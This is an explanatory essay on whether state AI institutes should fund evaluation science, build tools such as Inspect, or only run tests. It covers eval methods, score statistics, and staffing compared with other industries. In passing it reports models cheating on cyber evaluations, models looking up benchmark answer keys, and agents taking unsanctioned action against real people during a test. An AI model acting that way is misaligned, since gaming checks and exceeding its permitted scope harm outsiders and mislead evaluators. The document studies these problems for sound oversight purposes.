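# Should government AI institutes do evaluation science or only run tests?

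## What government AI institutes do, and why their role is disputed

Government AI institutes are state bodies that study and test the most advanced AI models, mainly the general-purpose language models behind chatbots and software agents. Britain founded the first, the AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025), in November 2023, and the United States announced its own at the same time. Others soon followed. In *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models*, Frazier, Knight and Patja (2025) counted ten such bodies worldwide, of which only the European Union's AI Office was a regulator.

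Britain's AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Some of the staff test new models before public release. Others do evaluation science, which is research into the methods, statistics and tools for measuring what AI systems can and will do. Running tests is the narrower activity of applying an existing evaluation to a particular model and reporting the result to a government, a developer or the public. People disagree about how much evaluation science a government should pay for, and about whether its institute should also set standards or audit companies.

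### How an evaluation works

A model evaluation, or "eval", is a structured attempt to measure a property of an AI system, such as its skill at breaking into computers or the strength of its safeguards. Much of the work lies outside the test questions themselves. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after the institute's first year of testing, describes that work in detail.

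Testers begin by choosing a risk and tracing a path to harm. For an attack on a power grid, they ask which skills the attacker lacks now and whether a model could supply them. The institute calls this risk modelling, and without it nobody can tell what a test score implies about danger. Ideally, the testers also set a capability threshold in advance, which is a level of ability that should trigger some protective action, and decide which results would count as crossing it.

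Then they write tasks. Some are sets of questions, and others have the model act as an agent, for instance in a "capture the flag" exercise, where it has to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. When testing the real harm would be too dangerous, testers use a substitute and have to show that it is a fair one. If the risk model concerns a novice, the prompts should read like a novice's, and the institute suggested taking them from recorded sessions with real novices. It also found that models' performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a poor result in one area is weak evidence about the rest.

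A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the tester asked badly. Getting the model's best performance is called elicitation. Testers reword prompts, change settings, train the model further on similar tasks, break its safeguards, and build "scaffolding", software that gives the model tools or queries it repeatedly. For the same reason, the institute wants companies to supply a version of each model that does not refuse harmful requests. With too little elicitation, testers underestimate a model's ability. They can also overestimate it if they tune the set-up on the tasks used for scoring, so the institute keeps separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

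Open questions are harder to score than multiple-choice ones, so experts write a marking scheme, a second language model applies it, and the testers check that model's marks against those of human experts. Partial credit helps testers judge how close the next model may be to passing a test that every current model fails.

The institute then has to interpret the scores, which mean little without a baseline such as an earlier model, a human expert, or a novice with an internet connection. The most direct baseline comes from an uplift study, in which researchers compare people who have the AI system with people who have only existing tools such as a search engine. These studies are slow, so the institute works in stages. It starts with automated tests, which take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If a result is worrying, staff do one to two weeks of manual work, followed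 if needed by several weeks of expert probing. Because there is little time before a model's release, staff write down their methods, and even a draft report, before they receive the model.

Several of these steps rest on unsettled science. The institute did not know how well the cheap tests predict the results of the expensive ones, and it conceded that a motivated attacker might elicit far more from a model than it had. In 2024 it treated the possibility that systems might be made to fail a test as a future concern. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses models that recognise a benchmark and look up its answer key, so that the score no longer measures the skill the benchmark is named for. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed rely on isolated, single-turn exchanges, which are quite unlike the long interactions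 of real use.

### What statistics adds to a score

Evaluation research helps determine whether a difference in scores reflects a difference in capability. For example, if models A and B each answered 100 questions, and A got 70% right and B got 75%, the gap alone would not show that B is more capable.

Treat the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a right-or-wrong score, the usual measure of how far it would wobble under a different draw, as

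$$SE=\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of questions. That comes to about 4.6 points for A and 4.3 for B. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{4.6^2+4.3^2}$, or about 6.3 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, roughly 12 points either way. A gap of 5 points sits well inside it and may be noise. Solving for *n*, each model would have to answer roughly 610 questions before a 5-point gap exceeded the margin.

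Even 610 is a little low, because if the true gap were exactly 5 points, the measured gap would exceed the margin only about half the time. Detecting it four times in five would take about 1,250 questions per model, according to Miller's sample-size formula.

If both models answer the same questions, the analyst can compare them question by question, and whatever makes a question hard for both partly cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores, this reduces the number of questions needed from 610 to about 306. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this paired comparison generally. Treating related questions as independent, however, makes results look more precise than they are. On one reading test, where many questions share a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

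In February 2026, the American measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The calculation above concerns the wider universe. If a ministry cares only about those 100 questions, perhaps because they cover every step of a known attack, the same formula overstates the uncertainty. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the fixed set but not across the wider universe. NIST applied its methods to 22 models on three benchmarks and found, among other things, that the difficulty labels supplied by the writers of one science test were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

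Evaluators often skip this kind of care. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. Better statistics would give a more accurate margin of error, but they would not fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

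### Five jobs for a state body

The argument over the institutes gets muddled because "evaluation" covers several jobs, with different products and different users.

| Job | What it produces | Who uses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Research on methods | Statistical techniques, new kinds of test, knowledge of where tests fail | Anyone who evaluates models |
| Building tools | Software and task sets that others can run | Other institutes, nonprofits, universities, companies |
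| Running tests | Findings about a particular model | Ministers, the developer, sometimes the public |
| Setting standards | Decisions on which tests, methods or thresholds count | Developers, auditors, buyers, regulators |
| Auditing | A verdict on whether a company or model meets a standard | Regulators, customers, the public |

NIST's statistical report belongs in the first row. The second row includes Inspect, free testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute, and Transect, which the institute introduced in October 2026 to help evaluators follow what an agent did during a long test.

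Standards can be voluntary. In January 2026 the US centre, the American institute's successor inside NIST, published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance on how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run a test, and analyse and report the results. Adoption is voluntary. Similarly, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published that autumn, the British AI Security Institute offered to help develop practices that could later inform formal standards, and said it did not want to impose requirements.

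Auditing is the job furthest from what the first institutes do. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wanted the system around those institutes to include auditing. It proposed certification schemes for outside evaluators and suggested that regulators might get the power to block a release that appears unsafe, according to UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI*.

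The jobs depend on one another. An auditor needs a standard to audit against, and the quality of that standard depends on the method behind it. Testing also informs guidance. The US centre based its draft guidance partly on its experience of testing frontier models with American companies. If a government funds one job and drops another, the one it keeps may get worse.

### The founding mandates

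Britain's institute was set up to do both research and testing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives it the mission of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI, and three functions: developing and conducting evaluations of advanced systems, driving foundational research on AI safety, and helping information flow between companies, governments, researchers and the public. Its research was to include "improving the science of evaluations", which included working out what claims an evaluation can support and why evaluators sometimes underestimate systems.

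The department also said that the institute was "not a regulator" and would not determine regulation, designate any system as safe, or be responsible for decisions to release one. The institute would not compete with private evaluation companies, and it would do research that universities and industry could not or did not do. Its access to models would depend on the companies' pledges.

The refusal to certify was partly scientific, since the department accepted that evaluations might not reveal the limits of a system's capabilities or give assurance that its safeguards work. A year later, in its early lessons, the AI Security Institute still judged the science too immature for certification. Anyone who wants a state auditor some day therefore has a reason to want the research first.

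The first American mandate leaned more towards standards. In a November 2023 press release, *At the Direction of President Biden*, the U.S. Department of Commerce placed the new institute within NIST and asked it to evaluate the most advanced models, facilitate standards for safety, security and testing, and provide test environments for researchers. The May 2024 strategy put science first. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* lists three goals: advancing the science of AI safety, spreading its practices, and supporting the institutions and communities around it. Like its British counterpart, the American institute could not compel anyone, and it tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release because those companies had agreed.

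When the British department argued for a government tester, most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that built them, outsiders could not verify the results, and there was no common standard of quality. The department also argued that only governments could run tests that depend on secret knowledge. For example, to judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know which steps are hard. It added that ministers could not regulate well what they did not understand. Christina Knight, a former adviser at the American institute, told Frazier and colleagues in an interview that many independent researchers lack the computing power for thorough safety research, and that governments can pay for it.

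These reasons do not all support the same institution. Checking a company's claims requires independence from the company, which a nonprofit with good access could also have. A shortage of computing power is a reason for public funding, which could go to universities. Secrecy most clearly supports having a government body, but it is a much stronger reason for that body to run certain tests than to publish statistical methods.

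### The two poles

The case for evaluation science begins with the economic argument that methods and testing software are public goods. One person's use does not use them up, and once they are published, it is hard to stop anyone from using them. A company that paid for them would capture little of the benefit, so markets will tend to supply too little. A sound method can also stay useful for years, whereas a test result is outdated when the next model arrives. Finally, an institute that runs tests without understanding their weaknesses can mislead ministers, who may act on a 5-point gap in scores that isn't real.

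The workload is another reason to leave much of the testing to others. Marc Warner, the chief executive of Faculty AI, a London company that was assisting the British institute, warned in early 2024 that the institute could end up "on the hook" for scrutinising many models. In the same interview, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *UK's AI Safety Institute 'needs to set standards rather than do testing'*, he predicted a backlog and urged the institute to write standards that other governments and companies could test to. Warner wanted the institute to focus on standards rather than research, but his point about capacity supports the case for either.

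The case for a narrow testing body starts with the state's unique access to classified knowledge of threats and, when companies cooperate, to models before release. Methods can come from elsewhere. Miller, for example, whose formulas appear above, works at Anthropic. Skilled staff are also scarce, and if they spend a month on a general-purpose tool, they can't spend it testing models that are about to be released. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) want the British institute to do more than pre-release testing, but even they call its technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. Test questions that become public can also end up in developers' training data. On this view, an institute should answer the government's urgent questions, keep its best tests private, and leave research papers to people who can publish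 freely.

Official descriptions of the role do not resolve the dispute. Kanishka Narayan (2026), in the parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence*, said the British institute's task was to build an evidence base on AI risks to inform government decisions. Both sides could accept that description, but they would disagree about whether existing tests are good enough to produce the evidence, and about who would do the missing research if the state stopped. The second question seems to me harder to answer from first principles, since a company's willingness to publish a statistics paper is weak evidence that it would pay for years of work on tests that might embarrass it.

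## Inspect: testing software built by a government and given away

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote its testing software, Inspect, for its own evaluations and released it to the public in 2024. Inspect is a framework that presents tasks to a model, runs the model and scores its answers. The tasks themselves are separate. People who think a state institute should build tools for the whole field will point to Inspect first, because many other evaluators now use it, including two well-known ones that gave up their own software for it.

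### From in-house tool to public release

JJ Allaire, the founder of the software company RStudio, developed Inspect during a sabbatical at the institute, according to *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025), which contains notes on a talk by Allaire. AISI's blog dates the release to 21 April 2024, though the official announcement came on 10 May. In the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, said she had cleared the software for release. The government hoped Inspect would lead to a consistent approach to safety evaluations around the world.

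Ten days later, in AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, listed Inspect as "Product 2", after government safety testing. The institute then had just over 30 technical researchers, so writing software for outsiders was a significant choice about how to use their time. Hogarth's reason was that academics, start-ups, large companies and governments all had a part in AI safety, and open software could help them work together across borders.

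The institute kept adding to Inspect. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* introduced a library of ready-made tests in November 2024, a joint project with the London organisation Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. In August 2025 the institute released a toolkit for isolating agents during tests, and in October 2025 it released ControlArena, a library for experiments on keeping untrustworthy AI agents under control.

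Inspect Scout, which the institute wrote about in early 2026, analyses transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did during a test. Evaluators need such a tool because a score alone doesn't show whether an agent failed because a tool was broken or passed by cheating. In July 2026 the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The institute called Scout "our" tool, but the software's package page, Meridian Labs' *Transcript Analysis for AI Agents*, lists Meridian Labs as the author. Allaire is now a founder at Meridian Labs, and the current documentation credits Inspect to both organisations, so the state is no longer its only developer.

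In June 2026 AISI published its Engineering Playbook, which covers the machinery around Inspect. It has five layers:

- Evaluate is the testing framework itself.
- Isolate matches the containment to the risk of the work.
- Connect manages and audits calls to the companies that host models.
- Run gives researchers a machine, data and computing power.
- Scale lets an organisation host the largest open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download.

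The institute argued that it should publish all this because every team attempting serious evaluation had been building the same things from scratch, mostly without writing them down.

### How a test runs

Inspect keeps the parts of an evaluation separate, so testers can swap one without rewriting the others. The first part is a dataset, in effect a table with one row per question. Each row has an input (the prompt) and a target (the right answer or guidance for marking).

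A solver then produces a response. The simplest solver sends the prompt to the model and collects the reply. A more elaborate one is an agent, which lets the model reason, call a tool, read the result and repeat until it submits an answer. The tools are functions that do things such as run a command or search the web. The agent's commands run inside a sandbox, which isolates them from outside systems and data. Finally, a scorer compares the response with the target, and a log records the whole run.

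AISI's *Inspect* documentation includes a capture-the-flag exercise of the kind described earlier. The dataset supplies each challenge and the files to copy into the sandbox. The agent can run shell commands and Python code, has three attempts, and must stop after 30 messages. The scorer passes the agent if the hidden text appears anywhere in its submitted answer.

Settings like these affect the score. An agent with three attempts will do at least as well as the same agent with one, and in 2026 the institute found that raising the limits on an agent's computing power changed its measured capability. The tester can also choose the grader. When a language model marks the answers, Inspect uses the model under test unless the tester names another. The log is as important as the score because it allows someone else to find out why two results differ. It stores the solver, every input, output and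 mark, the amount of text processed, and any errors.

Isolating the agents being tested is the hardest part to get right. In 2026 the institute disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October it described changes to its security and the work that remained. An evaluator building its own sandbox from scratch would face the same problem with fewer engineers.

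### Who uses it, and who gave up their own framework

Apollo Research, a British evaluator, had run tens of thousands of test samples on its own framework before it switched to Inspect. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives the arguments for and against the move. Apollo would lose control over design decisions and wait longer for new features. A general tool might be clumsier than one built for its own needs, and moving the existing tests could take weeks and introduce new bugs. But Apollo could stop duplicating work and share tests more easily, having found it painful to convert them for partners who used other software. It also expected Inspect to provide features, such as secure sandboxes, that would take Apollo months to build.

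Apollo decided on the basis of a three-month trial. It ran into problems but judged none of them fundamental, and the institute's developers impressed it. They often answered complex questions within minutes or hours and had many requested features working by the next morning.

METR, an American research nonprofit, built a framework called Vivaria in 2023. On the *Vivaria* website, METR now tells users that it is winding down work on new features and recommends Inspect for new projects. METR also publishes hawk, free software for running Inspect evaluations in the cloud.

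Use by other governments is harder to document. In autumn 2025 Arcadia Impact, which then maintained Inspect Evals under contract to the institute, named the US centre among its users. A British institute staff member said the Americans had based their version of Cybench, a cybersecurity test, on the public copy. In June 2025 Husain listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Grok, xAI's chatbot, as users. The evidence is firmer for Anthropic, because AISI's list of software built on Inspect includes Petri, Anthropic's framework for testing hypotheses about a model's alignment. Hugging Face and Groq, two AI infrastructure companies, also have projects on the list.

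Academics also use Inspect. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, runs on Inspect, partly to encourage others to adopt it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used Inspect only to test agents and relied on OpenCompass, another open framework, for most other tests.

| Date | Figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | More than 100 outside contributors to Inspect | Allaire, in his talk |
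| July 2025 | More than 70 ready-made tests | The maintainers of Inspect Evals |
| September 2025 | More than 90 ready-made tests | Arcadia Impact |
| June 2026 | More than 240 contributors and more than 200 ready-made tests | AISI |

All these figures come from the institute, from Inspect's creator or from people the institute was paying. They also measure contributors and tests, not users. The decisions by Apollo and METR to switch are better evidence, because both already had working software and switching took time.

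### The public-goods argument, with numbers

Openly licensed software is a public good in the sense given earlier. The argument for having a state institute supply it is that evaluators need much the same tools, and once someone has written a good general version, serving another user costs almost nothing. But an evaluator deciding alone counts only its own benefit, so it builds something narrow and cheap. Someone who cares about the whole field must therefore pay for the general version.

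Suppose ten evaluators would each need 12 staff-months to build their own framework, or 120 in total. (These numbers are invented to illustrate the argument.) A shared framework has to suit everyone, so suppose it takes 36 staff-months to build, and each evaluator needs 2 more to learn it and move its tests across. The total is then 36 + 20 = 56 staff-months, which is 64 fewer.

None of the ten would volunteer to build the shared framework, though. The one that did would spend 38 staff-months instead of 12, or 26 more, while the other nine would save 10 each, or 90 in all. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that everyone needs evaluation infrastructure in general, but nobody has enough reason to build it alone.

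In general, with *n* evaluators, sharing is cheaper when

$$S+nA<nB$$

where *S* is the cost of building the shared framework, *A* the cost of adopting it and *B* the cost of building a private one. With the numbers above, sharing pays from the fourth evaluator onwards. The size of *S* matters less as more evaluators join, so most of the weight falls on the gap between *A* and *B*. Apollo's estimates fit the assumption that adoption is cheaper: weeks to migrate, against months to build some single features.

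But adopting shared tests includes checking them. When Arcadia Impact asked staff at the British and American institutes about Inspect Evals, they described crashes, badly configured tools and failures that nobody had noticed. Some users did not trust the tests and ran their own quality checks, which duplicated effort. If checking took each evaluator another 5 staff-months, the shared total in the example would rise to 106 and the saving would shrink to 14. If adoption, including checking, took each evaluator 8.4 staff-months, there would be no saving. These complaints were about the library of tests, not the framework it runs on, and the case for sharing the framework is stronger.

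The maintainers knew about the problem. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how they compared each new test's results with published ones and investigated any gap of more than 5%. Such gaps were fairly common because the original researchers often left out settings. To save money, contributors often checked only a sample of the questions, limited to $100 or 10 to 20% of the data, so they could miss rare errors.

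The argument also works only if nobody else would pay, a premise that the sum leaves out. Even if none of the ten evaluators would fund the work alone, a foundation could, or the evaluators could agree to split the cost.

### What state money added

Governments are not the only suppliers of free testing frameworks. Before Inspect, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, had released the LM Evaluation Harness, and researchers at Stanford had released HELM. Hogarth credited earlier open-source AI projects as an inspiration and called Inspect an "effort to contribute back".

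Even so, Apollo and METR had both built their own frameworks, probably because the existing ones did not suit long tests of agents. The government contributed, in part, software designed for these tests by people who ran them every day. The institute used Inspect for nearly all its automated evaluations, so its staff encountered the faults first.

It also paid to maintain the software. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 open evaluation frameworks and classified 16,560 problems and requests that users had filed publicly. About 41% concerned connecting a framework to outside models, datasets and graders. Missing features, poor documentation and a failure to check inputs together made up 62%, and scoring errors only 8%. Most of this work is routine maintenance, and it never ends, because companies keep changing how software connects to their models.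 Researchers get little credit for it, but an institute can pay an engineer to do it. When Apollo explained its decision, it discussed the quality of the developers' support as much as the software.

The survey also found that fewer than a quarter of the frameworks report any measure of uncertainty with their scores. Inspect can report a standard error beside the accuracy, so users can get at least some of the statistics described earlier without knowing how to calculate them.

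Inspect has not ended the duplication. Not all of the 57 frameworks duplicate each other, since some are for vision and other fields, but Batzner and colleagues still found results in 31 formats. The main language-model frameworks, including Inspect, store results in ways that do not match. In an older example of the harm, LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on a well-known knowledge test under one framework and 48.8 under another. Batzner and colleagues' remedy is a common record for results, with converters for Inspect and other frameworks. By May 2026 it covered more than 22,000 models. Volunteers from dozens of universities and companies built it, which is some evidence that the field can supply a public good without a government in charge. However, the volunteers did not have to run untrusted agents safely or answer urgent requests from testers days before a model release.

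### A standard that nobody adopted

Apollo called Inspect the obvious "Schelling point" for evaluators, a choice that people converge on because each expects the others to make it. No standards body chose it and no law mentions it, but the institute wanted this kind of influence. In *Case Study*, written for the industry group OpenUK, Allaire (2024) argued that open release lets the institute influence the standards and practices that others follow. In September 2024, Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024) presented it to European administrations as an answer to the lack of standardised testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the industry standard if the British government keeps supporting it.

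Critics can fairly object that defaults are decisions about method. METR's switch from Vivaria to Inspect gives some evidence of how much they matter. METR (2026) ran the same tasks under both frameworks and estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a human takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes under Vivaria and 6.0 under Inspect, and o3's was 94 and 78. Both models scored significantly higher under Vivaria in a task-by-task comparison, and METR suspected that the prompts and the software around the model were responsible. Three other models showed no significant difference. On METR's newer set of tasks, the two frameworks gave almost identical results for three models, including GPT-4o and o3. The framework can therefore shift a score, but in this case the effect was small compared with METR's margins of error.

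A shared framework also spreads its mistakes. Abbas and colleagues warned that a central library of tests could become a single point of failure, and that an error in it could affect the research of everyone who used it. Zhao and colleagues give an example from the LM Evaluation Harness, which reported near-perfect scores on a set of summarising tasks because of a bug. A user discovered the bug only by comparing the output with published results. Having more users helps to find bugs that cause crashes, but a wrong score that looks plausible may go unnoticed until somebody runs a different framework, so it is useful that OpenCompass and others still exist.

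Inspect standardizes only how testers write and run a test. They still decide which tests count and what score is dangerous. Users can change its defaults, and an institute can run secret questions on the public software without revealing them. Apollo felt that the developers took its disagreements seriously, but they did so as a courtesy, and a formal standards process would have given Apollo a right to be heard.

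### Who keeps it running

An evaluator that drops its own software depends on somebody else's budget, and the history of Inspect Evals gives some reason for worry. In autumn 2025 Arcadia Impact asked the institute to fund 3.0 full-time-equivalent staff, up from 1.5. The institute offered £53,000 for three months, which paid for 1.2 after value-added tax. Arcadia estimated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to meet its response targets and would have fewer than 45. It appealed for $50,000, which private donors supplied. One donor, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, thought a large funder should be giving hundreds of thousands or millions.

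Donors had also paid for some of the framework's development. One programmer with a grant through the charitable funding platform Manifund made 56 changes to Inspect projects, including 28 to the framework itself. The work took seven months instead of the planned two.

By November 2026 another London nonprofit was looking after the library. According to Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* (2026), only people approved in advance can contribute code. Everyone else can report problems or list tests that they host themselves. This policy is narrower than the open invitation of 2024, though it may be sensible quality control.

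The main reply is that Inspect's licence lets anyone copy and change the code, so METR or Meridian Labs could continue developing it if Britain lost interest. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) treats this as a partial safeguard, because public tools survive a change in the institution but do little without a body that has the authority to act on the findings. The licence also doesn't fund the engineers who maintain the code. But with private frameworks, each evaluator would have to fund its own upkeep, which METR chose to stop doing.

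### Staff time and free-riding companies

The institute needed a framework whether or not it shared one. Sharing it added only the work of writing documentation, building general features, answering outsiders and reviewing their code. The institute's engineers could have spent that time testing models, but outsiders' contributions offset part of it. In 2026 the institute released the Playbook and other tools while also publishing tests of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra. This shows that it could do both, though not how many more tests it might have run otherwise.

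The known part of the cost is the work Arcadia Impact had delivered under its contracts by autumn 2025, worth about £110,000, or roughly 0.17% of the institute's £66 million a year. This excludes the institute's own engineers, who would cost far more. They are also the hardest people for it to replace, so their hours are a better measure of what the institute gives up than the money is.

The last complaint is that taxpayers are subsidising companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which could easily pay. They could, but a licence fee would be a poor way to collect the money, because it would put off universities and small evaluators and give the companies a reason to keep separate software. One purpose of Inspect was to have developers and outside testers run the same tests in the same way. A free tool may also weaken the market for nonprofit alternatives, as Vivaria's decline suggests,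 but a fee would help them only by making Inspect worse. Asking the companies to pay for upkeep is more reasonable. Their engineers benefit when somebody fixes a broken test, and in autumn 2025 a government contract and a few private donors paid for those repairs.

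## Who should test what: lessons from nine other industries and the place of nonprofits

Governments decided long ago who should inspect aircraft, nuclear plants and company accounts, and they gave some of the work to people outside the civil service. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine such arrangements in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024) to work out which AI tests a state institute should run itself and which it could leave to firms and nonprofits. They also estimated how many people the state would need. They later retitled the paper *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* and last revised it in August 2025.

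### How the nine industries divide the work

The nine cases come from sectors that count as critical infrastructure in the United States, the European Union and Britain. Stein and colleagues kept the sectors with the fastest innovation, measured by patents, and picked typical products or security systems within them. Eight cases are American: the airworthiness of civil aircraft, medical software, radio devices, the annual reports of public companies, ratings of financial securities, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, defence contractors and the power grid. The ninth is EU oversight of large online platforms.

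For each case they asked who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. (They use "audit" broadly, to include evaluations.) Developing the audit is the step closest to evaluation science. Then they scored the conditions in each industry. Four of the conditions make up what they call criticality:

- how uncertain the risks are
- how badly outsiders could suffer
- how much it costs to verify a company's claims
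- how sensitive the information is

They also scored how concentrated the market is, how rare the auditors' skills are and how much public attention the industry gets. Few of the conditions can be measured directly, so they used stand-ins, such as Britain's National Risk Register for harm to outsiders, salaries for rare skills and counts of Google News results for public attention. Each condition got a score of 1, 2 or 3.

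Nuclear cybersecurity had the highest average, at 2.7, followed by aviation at 2.4 and medical software at 2.3. Radio devices and company accounts had the lowest, at 1.4. In the top three industries, and for online platforms, a public body takes part in all three steps. For radio devices, company accounts, securities ratings and the power grid, a public body helps write the rules but leaves collecting and judging to others.

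Stein and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between independence and efficiency. When a mistake could kill outsiders and checking is expensive, governments want an auditor with no obligations to the company. When there are thousands of routine checks, as with radio devices, a public body can't keep up, and private firms can hire faster. A concentrated market makes the state's job easier because there are fewer products to inspect.

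They derive a decision procedure from this. A government first asks whether an audit is critical. If it is, the auditor should be a public body or a government-appointed specialist. The government then asks who has the staff, skills and access, or could acquire them quickly. If there are many audits and they need no sensitive information, private firms can do them.

AI is hard to place on the scale because its average ranges from 1.7 to 2.9, depending on what one assumes about the industry. The lower figure is below the power grid's 1.9, and the upper one is above nuclear cybersecurity's average. A government therefore can't use the comparison with other industries to decide whether AI needs a state inspector, but one that already thinks AI is as dangerous as nuclear power can use it to see what other governments did in that position.

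Secrecy seems to require a government tester only in combination with other conditions, though it looked like the clearest reason for one. The appendix scores information about power-grid security and radio devices as highly sensitive, yet private parties do most of the checking in both industries. (The main text calls the information about radio devices less sensitive.) A government can also give a private tester a security clearance.

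A more basic limitation is that Stein and colleagues describe who audits what but, as they acknowledge, do not measure whether the audits work. They assume that a regime is effective when the auditor suits the industry's conditions. But a regime can also survive because an industry lobbied for it or nobody has revisited it, and nine cases are too few to separate these explanations.

### Which AI tests would go to the state

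Their division of labour depends heavily on how much access the tester has to a model. In black-box testing, the tester sends the model inputs and sees only its outputs, as an ordinary user does. In white-box testing, the tester can also examine the model's internal workings. Grey-box testing is anything in between.

| Kind of check | What it involves | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Reviewing how the company manages risk, quality and emergencies | Private auditors under public oversight |
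| Security | Testing whether outsiders could get at the company's systems and data | Mostly private auditors under public oversight |
| Benchmarks | Black-box runs of standard questions | Private evaluators under public oversight |
| Deep tests for critical risks | Grey- or white-box work, often with domain experts and extensive tooling | A public body, with specialists it appoints |

This would move some of the institutes' present work to private firms. A competent firm could run many of the British institute's quick automated tests, while the later expert probing is better suited to the state. The split is not clean, though, because even an automated test may need a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and developers don't give that to every firm that asks.

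Stein and colleagues want institutes to carry out critical audits partly to develop a science of evaluations. They also want institutes to build up other evaluators through training and shared standards, and give Inspect as an example. In several of the nine industries, including aviation and medical software, public bodies learned enough from years of access to companies' information to write more standardized guidelines, and private auditors gradually took over some of the work. On this account, testing gives institutes material for the research they must do before they can hand any work over.

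*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers developing evaluations separately from conducting them. It lists conflicts of interest among the main difficulties when companies assess their own models, and notes that the line between developing an evaluation and conducting one is sometimes blurred. Someone who rewrites a prompt halfway through a test because the model misinterpreted it, for instance, is both developing the evaluation and conducting it.

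One reason not to leave the learning entirely to private parties is that they often know the most but may not share it. Stein and colleagues cite oil companies' research on climate change and the information that auditors withheld in the Enron scandal. They propose giving public bodies a legal right to information from both developers and private auditors.

### How many people it would take

Using two methods, Stein and colleagues concluded that a public body in a jurisdiction like the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of auditing staff.

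For the top-down estimate they counted the people who audit an industry for the American government, divided by the industry's revenue, and multiplied by the $25 billion that they took as the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024:

$$N=\frac{F}{R}\times 25$$

Here *F* is the number of audit staff and *R* is revenue in billions of dollars. Aviation has about 1,822 audit staff and $63 billion of revenue, which gives 723 people for AI. The paper reports a range around each result.

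| Industry | Present audit staff | Scaled to the AI industry of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250 to 2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600 to 900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250 to 400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100 to 200 |
| Radio devices, accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

The nuclear row deserves little weight. Its figure of 36 auditors comes from an office of 108 people, on the assumption that they divide their time equally among several duties. The appendix puts the American market for nuclear cybersecurity at $0.36 billion, so the formula gives 2,500 people, which is outside the paper's own range. Because the market is so small, the ratio is very sensitive to errors.

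Revenue is also a poor guide to the workload, as Stein and colleagues concede. At $100 billion of revenue, the aviation ratio would give about 2,900 people, even if the same few companies were still releasing the same number of models. And testing a given model takes as much work in a small country as in a large one.

The bottom-up estimate avoids this problem. Stein and colleagues sent experts a worksheet, and 11 people at AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits answered. The estimate covers what one model would require within one to three years if AI turned out to be highly critical. A run of automated benchmarks would take one to three people one week. Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, would take 10 to 100 people one month. Probing the model's tendencies with white-box access, studying how people interact with it, and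 assessing its effects on society would each take the same.

Judging the evidence and managing the project add 5 to 25 staff-months, which brings the total for these larger items to 45 to 425 staff-months per model. An institute that examined ten models a year would need roughly 40 to 350 people. Adding up the ends of the ranges exaggerates the spread, and there were only 11 answers, but the estimate is at least based on the work involved.

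### What the two institutes have

The British institute, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, falls within that range. It could examine several models a year in depth if most of its people did nothing else. But they also write software, do research and advise ministers, so it probably has to choose.

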